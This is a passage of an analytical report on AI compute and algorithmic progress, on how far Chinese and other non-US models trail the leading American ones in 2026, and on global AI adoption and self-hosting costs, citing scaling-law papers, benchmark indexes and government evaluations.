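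Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data was the main source of gains, though he saw signs that new designs such as DeepSeek's latent attention were starting to contribute more. The best data may also be getting less accessible. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI, including simulated environments in which models practise tasks, and universities cannot download these environments.

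### A gap that widens and then narrows

Each doubling of compute improves a model less than the previous doubling did, so the leader's advantage in performance may not keep growing even if its advantage in compute does. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues on this basis that "meek" models, built on small budgets, will eventually perform almost as well as the best ones.

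They start from a scaling law based on the Chinchilla research,

*L*(*C*) = 1070 × *C*<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7,

where *L* is the error a model makes when it predicts the next token, and 1.7 is the part that no model can remove. Two developers begin with the same compute, *C*<sub>0</sub>. The meek developer spends $1,000 on training every year and gains only from cheaper hardware (*g*<sub>h</sub> = 1.4 times a year) and better algorithms (*g*<sub>a</sub> = 2.8). The leader gains from both and also raises its spending each year (*g*<sub>i</sub> = 3.57). After *t* years the gap between their errors is

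Δ*L* = *A*[(*g*<sub>a</sub>*g*<sub>h</sub>)<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub>]<sup>−α</sup> − *A*[(*g*<sub>a</sub>*g*<sub>h</sub>*g*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub>]<sup>−α</sup>,

with *A* = 1070 and α = 0.155. Both terms shrink towards zero. The leader's shrinks faster, so the gap widens at first. Later the leader has almost no avoidable error left, while the meek developer is still improving. The gap is largest when its rate of change is zero, which happens at

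*t* = ln[ln(*g*<sub>a</sub>*g*<sub>h</sub>*g*<sub>i</sub>)/ln(*g*<sub>a</sub>*g*<sub>h</sub>)] / (α ln *g*<sub>i</sub>) = ln(2.64/1.37)/(0.155 × 1.27) ≈ 3.3 years.

The years are counted from when the meek developer's budget was enough for a state-of-the-art model. For a budget of $1,000, that was 2017, so the gap would have peaked in 2020. The table applies the formula to a starting compute of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, the amount the paper assumes $1,000 buys.

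| Years | Leader's compute as a multiple of the meek developer's | Meek model's error | Leader's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

The last row is unrealistic, because the leader would have to spend about $110 trillion on one training run, roughly what the whole world produces in a year. Its spending would have to slow long before that, so the gap would close sooner.

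The date of the peak depends most on the exponent. The exponent from Kaplan's earlier scaling law, 0.057, gives about nine years. Epoch AI's more recent estimates, that frontier training compute grows 5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold, again give 3.3 years. The gap would peak after about two years if algorithms improved tenfold a year, and after nearly five if they improved only 1.57-fold.

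People who only want to run models should catch up faster. In the paper's version for inference, a user with a fixed budget per token can afford a larger model every year, until they can afford the best one available. Data from a website that tracks commercial models fits this prediction, with models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens moving closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the best models to models with a fixed number of parameters, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget. That gap seemed to stay constant or grow.

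The biggest uncertainty is whether prediction error measures what people care about. It measures how well a model imitates a fixed body of human text, which can teach the model only a limited amount. Reasoning models also learn by trying to solve problems and seeing what works, so they may acquire skills that the text does not contain. *Meek Models* leaves open whether its conclusion applies to them.

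### Success rates and task lengths

A year later, some of the same researchers showed that the conclusion depends on how one measures performance. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) consider any measure *P*(*C*) that never falls as compute *C* rises. The meek developer's effective compute grows over time *t* as *a*<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub> and the leader's as *b*<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub>, with *b* > *a* > 1. They ask whether the leader's performance advantage, *P*(*b*<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub>) − *P*(*a*<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub>), shrinks to zero as *t* grows.

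If the measure has an upper limit, as the share of exam questions answered correctly does, the gap always closes, because both developers approach the same limit. If the measure has no limit, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than log log *C*, meaning that *P*(*C*)/log log *C* falls to zero. The proof for unlimited measures requires that, when performance is plotted against log log *C*, the slope eventually only rises or only falls. This excludes measures that alternate forever between spurts and plateaus.

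The double logarithm comes from exponential growth. The logarithm of *a*<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub> is *t* ln *a* + ln *C*<sub>0</sub>, so over time the ratio between the two developers' logarithms approaches ln *b*/ln *a*. Taking the logarithm again turns this ratio into a constant difference. With the growth rates from *Meek Models*, the difference settles at ln(2.64/1.37), or about 0.66. On a measure that rises with log *C*, the gap would widen by 1.27 every year.

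Few useful unbounded measures grow as slowly as log log *C*. Increasing *C* from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP raises log log *C* by the same amount as increasing it from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>48</sup> FLOP.

Both kinds of measure can reflect the same underlying skill. Suppose a model fails at each of a task's *n* steps with probability ε. It completes the task with probability (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the longest task it completes at least half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. The invented error rates below show what happens as both developers improve.

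| | Error per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, now | 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| Leader, now | 0.5% | 95.1% | 138 steps |
| Follower, later | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Leader, later | 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,931 steps |

The leader's advantage on the 10-step task falls from 4.7 percentage points to 0.9, but its advantage in task length grows from 69 steps to more than 6,000.

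METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the length of task leading models can handle has doubled roughly every four months since 2023. At that rate, the models of a developer who stays one year behind can always handle tasks an eighth as long as the leader's can. When the leader reaches 8 hours, the follower is at 1 hour. A year later they are at 64 and 8 hours, so the gap has grown from 7 hours to 56 while the follower is still one year behind.

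The right measure depends on the use. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks a model's code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in each stretch of work. For this engineer, models trained with less compute will eventually be almost as good as the best. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and will keep benefiting from models trained with more compute.

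| Use | Suitable measure | Does the gap close? |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a letter or summarising a report | Share of results that are good enough | Yes |
| Programming with frequent checks | Success rate on tasks of a fixed length | Yes |
| Leaving an agent to run a long project | Longest task it can complete | Not if length keeps rising as a power of compute |
| Trading, or competing for a contract | Performance compared with rivals | The leader can keep winning even as the gap shrinks |

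Chess illustrates the difference. A program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat human players gains nothing from a stronger program. But when two programs play each other, the stronger one still usually wins.

People in countries with little compute should therefore have access to close to the highest quality for many everyday uses, while long independent projects may continue to favour whoever has the most chips. But people may also start to ask for more, so a use that seemed to have an upper limit may no longer have one. For example, once every model can write a short program, employers may start to expect whole applications.

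The theorems concern the very long run and give no dates. They also assume that everyone shares in hardware and algorithmic progress. Secrecy or export controls could slow the follower's growth and delay convergence. Convergence would still happen on measures with an upper limit if the follower's effective compute kept growing exponentially.

### How fast do methods improve?

How long a follower has to wait depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates range from less than 2-fold to 60-fold a year. The best-known estimate, from the 2024 study led by Ho, is about 3-fold a year. It covers only pretraining, and with updated data its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

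Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of prediction error. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

capability = *k* ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *b* represents the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). Their averages were Δ*b* = 0.297 and *k* = 0.168, which gives about 6.

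The result is very sensitive to *k*. To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues needed models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same methods, and they had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta. Using Llama 2 gave 4-fold progress a year, but using Llama 3.1 gave 20-fold. When extra compute seems to help less, the formula attributes more of the progress to better methods.

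The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of capability, it tracks over time the least training compute that any model had used so far to reach that level, then combines the results using subjective weights. One commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, thought 60-fold was an overestimate but 3-fold, which leaves out distillation and post-training, was too low for developers who are catching up.

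The last column of the table shows how long a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs to match the leader's current model through better methods alone, calculated as ln(*r*)/ln(*g*).

| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain | Time to make up a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, public data and recipes | 1.57 | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining to 2023, at growing scale | 2.1 | 3.1 years |
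| Ho's 2024 study | Pretraining | 3 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores | 6 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI (best guess) | All training, including post-training | 10 | 1 year |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing capabilities | 60 | 7 months |

Most of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes. Catch-up estimates may count distillation as progress, although it doesn't help the leader, who has no stronger model to learn from. Estimates based on benchmarks also rise if developers tune their models to the tests. Patel and Han's figure is low partly because their models were too small to benefit from methods that work best at scale.

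Limited data adds to the uncertainty. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after the US company xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a 5-fold efficiency gain in a month, or 5<sup>12</sup>-fold (about 244 million) in a year. The statistical study from 2024 avoids such absurd results, but it assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argues, in a critique that Ho takes seriously, that correcting this could make the estimated rate up to nine times lower.

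Similar estimates of efficiency gains may also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that look almost the same: Epoch AI's halving time of eight months (about 2.8-fold a year), Amodei's guess of about 4-fold a year, and the 3-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the prices of open-weight models. Epoch AI's figure is for the compute needed to train a model, while Gundlach and colleagues' figure is for the cost of running one.

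The highest rates are hard to believe over long periods. Ho notes that 10-fold progress a year would have made DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, though their designs are not that different. His best guess is still 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold, because he thinks better data and methods that depend on scale explain much of the gain. More cautious summaries give lower rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites 2- to 6-fold, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold.

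A high rate of efficiency gains does not by itself help developers with little compute catch up, because the leader improves as well. In April 2026, Epoch AI asked which kinds of progress help the follower more than the leader. New inventions probably don't, since richer laboratories can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from companies with plenty of compute. Leaders and followers can copy each other's published methods, and even a perfect copy takes months to train while the leader moves ahead.

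Distillation is the main exception. Epoch AI guesses that it can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, though probably less than tenfold. The savings are limited because small models can't absorb everything. On the 2024 AIME, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. If distillation cut the compute a follower needed fivefold, a tenfold gap in compute would shrink to the equivalent of twofold. With methods improving threefold a year, the follower would then match the leader's current model in about eight months instead of 25.

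## How far behind are the models of countries with less compute?

Estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones in 2026 range from about six weeks to 18 months. The estimates differ partly because people use different tests and report the gap differently: as points on a test, as months since the leader reached the same level, or as the share of tasks each model completes.

### Points, months and tasks

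In May 2026 figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined benchmark scale, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after K2.6, scored 159.4, almost 8 points more. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before K2.6, also scored higher, so K2.6 was about five months behind.

A follower's delay in months and its gap in points can move in opposite directions if the leader speeds up. If the leader gains one point a month and the follower is six months behind, the gap is six points. If the leader later gains three points a month and the follower cuts its delay to four months, the gap grows to 12 points.

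Most published figures for the delay give the time since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best one today. The delay can also be defined as the time the follower will need to match the leader's best current model, which requires a forecast.

The share of tasks completed depends on how hard the tasks are. The US testing centre CAISI (2026) assumes that a model of capability θ completes a task of difficulty δ with probability

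*p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

CAISI converts θ into a score on which every 200 points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 800, each with a margin of error of 28 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are roughly 13 times V4-Pro's. The table shows what this means for three invented tasks.

| Task | V4-Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance of success | Difference |
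|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 99.8% | 3 percentage points |
| Medium | 50% | 93% | 43 percentage points |
| Very hard | 1% | 12% | 11 percentage points |

CAISI's actual results show a similar pattern. On three mathematics competitions, V4-Pro solved 96 to 97% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 96 to 100%. On PortBench, which tests how well a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Someone who looked only at the mathematics scores would conclude that DeepSeek had caught up.

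### The main measurements

Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 came from the United States. Using data up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 ECI points behind. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this is nearly a comparison between countries, but it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max.

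The scores are uncertain enough that estimates of the delay could be off by months. Epoch AI's interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that range would make K2.6 slightly worse than GPT-5, which was eight months old when K2.6 came out, while a score at the top would make it about as good as any model available at the time.

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own test results implied a gap of only about two months. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants America to stay ahead, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

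Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* put the American lead at 2.7% in March, on a ranking based on which of two answers users prefer. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper *China Daily*.

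Percentage gaps mean little on a user-preference ranking because, as with Elo ratings in chess, only the difference between two scores matters. If the best American model has 1,500 points and the best Chinese one has 1,460, the gap is 2.7% and users prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing anyone's preferences.

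Scores also tend to bunch together at the top of such rankings. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) modelled developers as contestants who choose which skills to invest in. In their model, scores can converge if extra investment brings smaller and smaller improvements. The top of a large public ranking did become more crowded, although developers kept their particular strengths.

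| Source | What it compares | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models on the ECI | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on the ECI | January–May 2026 | 4 months, 8 points |
| Stanford | Chinese and US models in users' preferences | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro and US models | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Minutes of a DeepSeek investor meeting (unconfirmed) | DeepSeek and the leading US laboratories | July 2026 | 12–18 months |
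| Ahmed | Chinese and US models, as a warning about the future | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

### Why public benchmarks can flatter the follower

The questions in public benchmarks appear on web pages, so developers may train models on them by accident. Developers may also train on similar tasks to raise their scores. Private benchmarks keep the questions or answers secret, which makes both harder.

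In a spring 2026 comparison, open-weight models trailed closed models by about 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each score.

Some of that difference may come from how people run private tests. To keep their questions secret, testers often avoid the Chinese developer's own service and run the model through another company that promises not to store data. If that company sets up the model badly, the model scores lower than it should. Some private tests may also favour American developers. For example, OpenAI has had access to questions from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

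Faulty hosting is unlikely to explain the whole difference between public and private tests. CAISI ran V4-Pro on chips it rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked the installation by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. It still found an eight-month delay.

Changing the tests can also change the measured gap between the same models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines about ten benchmarks into an index from 0 to 100. At the end of April, K2.6 scored 54 and GPT-5.5 scored 60, according to the company's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By mid-June the company had revised the index and listed the two models at 43 and 55, so the gap had doubled from 6 points to 12.

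In September, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private tests in its index to 40%, saying this would make the index harder for developers to game. It later raised the weight to 45%. But Chinese models do well on some private tests. On one test of how well models automate office work, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 62.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then one of the two highest-ranked models overall, scored 68.5%.

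Estimates of the trend also differ. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, used the Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag of open-weight models fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by June 2026. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

The starting points explain part of this contradiction. The ten-month delay is for DeepSeek-V3, which only matched a model from early 2024. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which beat several scores OpenAI's first reasoning model had reached about four months earlier. A trend that starts with V3 is therefore more likely to show a shrinking delay than one that starts with R1.

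### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, came closer to the best American models than any Chinese model released earlier that year. It scored 57 on the index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). It also came second on a private test of long office projects. It cost an average of $0.94 per task, about a third of Fable 5's $2.75.

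scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated K3's delay on two scales. On the Artificial Analysis index it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI, K3 had a preliminary score of 155.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

The two scales weigh abilities differently. Agent tasks and fairly short programming tasks made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at both. The ECI also accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, and its data included FrontierMath, on which K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

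The tests Moonshot chose also favoured K3. It published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent skills, and none tested cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or very long texts.

Cybersecurity was a weakness for K3. The British and American government testing institutes gave it 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never reached the most serious level, running any code it chose, while the best American models reached it on about 20 of the tasks.

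The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17 and the best American models got to between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models completed it in six and seven. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the results compare what the models can do, not what ordinary users can get them to do.

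### The models since Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It is the same size as K3 but has had more post-training (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The weights can be downloaded from Moonshot AI.

At first K3.1 Pro appeared to have almost caught up. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (字母榜, 2026) reports that the model also scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of command-line work, which was the highest score Artificial Analysis had measured for any model.

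Four days later Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index, which has harder tasks and gives private tests 60% of the weight. The best Chinese model was now 12 points behind the best American one, up from 3, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

Four complex agent tests make up 55% of Version 5, and models' scores on them differ widely. In a test of independent scientific research, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 13%. In a test of realistic software engineering, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% and V4.1-Flash, the best open-weight model at the time, scored 28%.

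American companies then released stronger models. The table shows the scores on 8 December, as Huxiu reported them.

| Model | Country | Score on version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | US | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | US | 62 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | US | 57 |
| MiniMax-M4 | China | 47 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 47 |
| GLM-5.4 | China | 42 |

The ten highest-ranked models all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models were 18 points behind Fable 5.2 and 15 behind GPT-6.2 Astra. In a little over a month, the best American score had risen by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

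Some Chinese models had also lost their price advantage. GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task, compared with $1.01 for GPT-6.2 Sol, and scored 15 points lower. Earlier in the year, the Chinese model V4-Pro was much cheaper than GPT-5.5. In June, Artificial Analysis put their costs at $0.04 and $0.99 per task, though GPT-5.5 scored 11 points higher.

### Unreleased models

All these comparisons measure from the date a developer releases a model, but its staff may have used the model for weeks or months before that. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April, and even then only selected organisations could use it.

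scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI score at 161, by converting a score that Anthropic had published on its own scale. That is more than 5 points above K3, which came out three months after the announcement. From Moonshot's past rate of improvement, scaling01 expected the company to reach 161 around the end of December 2026, between 7 and 11 months after Anthropic announced the model.

Chinese developers also test their models before release, so only the difference in waiting time affects the gap. scaling01 suggests that American laboratories' more thorough safety testing could add about a month. The true gap is therefore probably larger than the published figures, but outsiders can't tell by how much, because they seldom learn when a laboratory finished training a model.

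### Europe, South Korea, India and the Gulf

In September the seven highest-ranked laboratories on the Artificial Analysis index were all American or Chinese. *State of the AI Model Landscape*, Conffab's summary of a talk about the index, describes the United States and China as dominant and France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as notable contributors.

In autumn 2026 the best open-weight model from outside China was Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, with a score of 31, according to Artificial Analysis. No open-weight model from Europe, South Korea, India or the Gulf can therefore have scored higher, though closed models from those places could have. The best Chinese models scored between 46 and 55 that autumn, depending on the version of the index.

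One such closed model is Mistral Medium 3, which France's Mistral released in May 2025. It scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's ECI, compared with 139.3 for DeepSeek's R1 and 146.8 for OpenAI's o3. Anthropic had reached about the same level in October 2024, so Mistral was about seven months behind, no longer than China's average delay.

That figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Mistral Medium 3 runs from 124.9 to 136.5, and its lower end is below the score of GPT-4, which was more than two years old when Mistral Medium 3 was released. The result is also from 2025, and the scores of open-weight models in autumn 2026 suggest that developers outside the United States and China have since fallen further behind, at least among those who publish their weights.

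### Did the gap narrow or widen in 2026?

The table uses the ECI to compare Moonshot's models with leading American ones because the ECI keeps one scale as benchmarks are added and dropped. The Artificial Analysis index changed too often in 2026 to give a consistent trend. The January and April scores come from Epoch AI, and the July scores come from scaling01.

| Date | Moonshot model | Leading US model | Gap in points | Delay in months |
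|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) | 6 | Nearly 6 |
| April | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | 8 | 5 |
| July | Kimi K3 (155.5, preliminary) | Claude Fable 5 (160) | 4.5 | 4.4–5.3 |

The delay fell from nearly six months to about five, but the change is well within the uncertainty of the scores. The gap in points grew and then shrank, partly because it depends on which company has just released a model.

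The gap in points widened in the autumn. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, so the best American score had risen by 14 points since June. A Chinese developer that was still five months behind in early December would have scored about 160, the same as Fable 5. The gap would then have been 14 points, three times as large as in July, even though the delay was the same.

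The delay may also have started to grow. Huxiu argues that American labs are speeding up because AI now does part of their research. At Anthropic, the share of model-development tasks that Claude led under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Chinese labs can use AI in the same way, but they have fewer chips to run it on.

Chinese developers' lag in months therefore did not grow during the first half of 2026 and may have shrunk slightly. By December the gap in points had widened, but it was too early to tell whether the lag in months had also grown.

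## Who in the world can now use, adapt or train advanced models?

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it was about five months behind the best American models. People in many countries could use it for a few dollars per million tokens. To run it on their own machines, they needed more than a terabyte of fast memory. Very few countries outside the United States and China could have trained it.

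### Using a model through a service

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to InfoQuest's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026). The share was highest in the United Arab Emirates (73.3%) and Singapore (64.3%), and was 13.4% in Thailand. The United States ranked 21st, with 33.0%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). American companies build most of the leading models, but people elsewhere evidently don't need a domestic model to use AI widely.

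Microsoft bases these estimates on anonymised data from its own products and adjusts them for each country's devices and internet access. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the data is limited for Russia, Iran and parts of China, and that the estimates for some countries are regional averages.

The table compares richer countries (the "Global North") with poorer ones (the "Global South"). The first three columns come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and the last from IT之家.

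| Share of working-age people who use AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

AI use grew at nearly the same rate in richer and poorer countries, so the gap between them in percentage points widened by more than a quarter. Over the same period, the price of a given capability fell several-fold. Cheaper AI may have helped use in poorer countries grow as fast as in richer ones, but it did not help them catch up.

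Many people in poorer countries cannot get online. About 90% of people in the Global North use the internet, compared with 66% in the Global South. Dividing AI users by internet users gives roughly 31% in the North and 23% in the South, so internet access accounts for about half of the relative gap in AI use. This calculation is rough, partly because Microsoft's estimates already depend on internet access. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found, in *AI Diffusion Technical Report*, that AI use rises strongly with national income across 147 economies, but that demand for AI is considerable among people in poorer countries who are online.

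Price matters more once people are online. Someone who asks a model 20 questions a day and gets 1,000-token answers uses 600,000 output tokens a month, which would cost $1.31 at R1's launch price and $9 at K3's. Those amounts are 1.3% and 9% of income for someone who earns $100 a month, but both are below 0.2% for someone who earns $5,000. Free chatbots therefore matter most to people with low incomes, who probably also had the fewest alternatives when DeepSeek began rationing its free service in November 2026.

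DeepSeek is most popular where American services are scarce. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, though the data for China and Russia is among the least reliable. People in Africa use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft attributes this to the free chatbot, which requires no credit card, and the open licence, as well as promotion by Huawei and deals with telephone companies. Few people in South Korea or Israel use DeepSeek, although it is just as cheap there. A low price seems to attract users mainly where American companies are absent or expensive.

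Language can matter as much as price. The share of people in South Korea who use AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later, partly because OpenAI's models had become much better at Korean. On the country's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. Government programmes also contributed, as did a craze for AI-generated pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. AI use also grew quickly in Japan after OpenAI's models nearly closed the gap between their Japanese and English test scores. These models were American and closed, so Chinese gains in efficiency can explain little of the growth in either country.

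Speakers of smaller languages have gained less. Countries like Malawi and Laos, whose main languages provide little training text, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. A widely used test of general knowledge covers 14 languages besides English, including Swahili and Yoruba, but not Lao or Malawi's Chichewa. Developers can therefore report high multilingual scores without knowing how well their models work in those two languages.

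### Running a model on one's own machines

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so storing the parameters alone takes at least five chips (1,400 ÷ 288 ≈ 4.9). Five chips leave only 40 gigabytes for the KV caches of users' conversations and everything else. A server with eight B300s is more realistic because it leaves about 900 gigabytes.

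The table gives the minimum for several open-weight models, assuming that every parameter takes 4 bits.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the parameters | Minimum hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Five B300s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | Three B300s |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 276 GB | One B300, with almost no room for users |
| Largest Qwen-based model distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 16 GB | One consumer graphics card with 24 GB |

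A mixture of experts does not lower this minimum. DeepSeek and Moonshot have cut the computation per token much more than the memory needed to run their models at all.

Few organisations would save money by running K3 themselves. If a B300 rents for $5 an hour, eight of them cost about $350,000 a year. The same money would buy about 23 billion output tokens from Moonshot at K3's launch price, enough for 64,000 answers of 1,000 tokens every day. A small ministry would never use that many, so it would pay extra for independence, and it would also need engineers to run the system. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the cost of a national system for government and critical infrastructure at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, an amount many countries could afford.

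Much smaller models run on a gaming computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its August 2025 finding that the best models that fit on a consumer graphics card performed as well as the leading models from no more than a year earlier. If that is still true, the best such model in December 2026 is at least about as good as GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model at the start of the year. It could still be up to 20 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benchmarks may also overstate small models' abilities, because these models can learn to do well on common types of question but have less room for general knowledge.

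Small models are good enough for many jobs. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing economies can gain most from "small AI", meaning cheap models for particular tasks that people adapt to local languages and needs. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that researchers at Nvidia have made a similar case for companies. They estimate that small models cost 10 to 30 times less than frontier ones and can handle most of the steps in an AI agent's work. A clinic does not need K3 to transcribe patients' notes, but a government trying to find flaws in its own software before foreign hackers do would probably want the best model it could get.

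### Adapting a model

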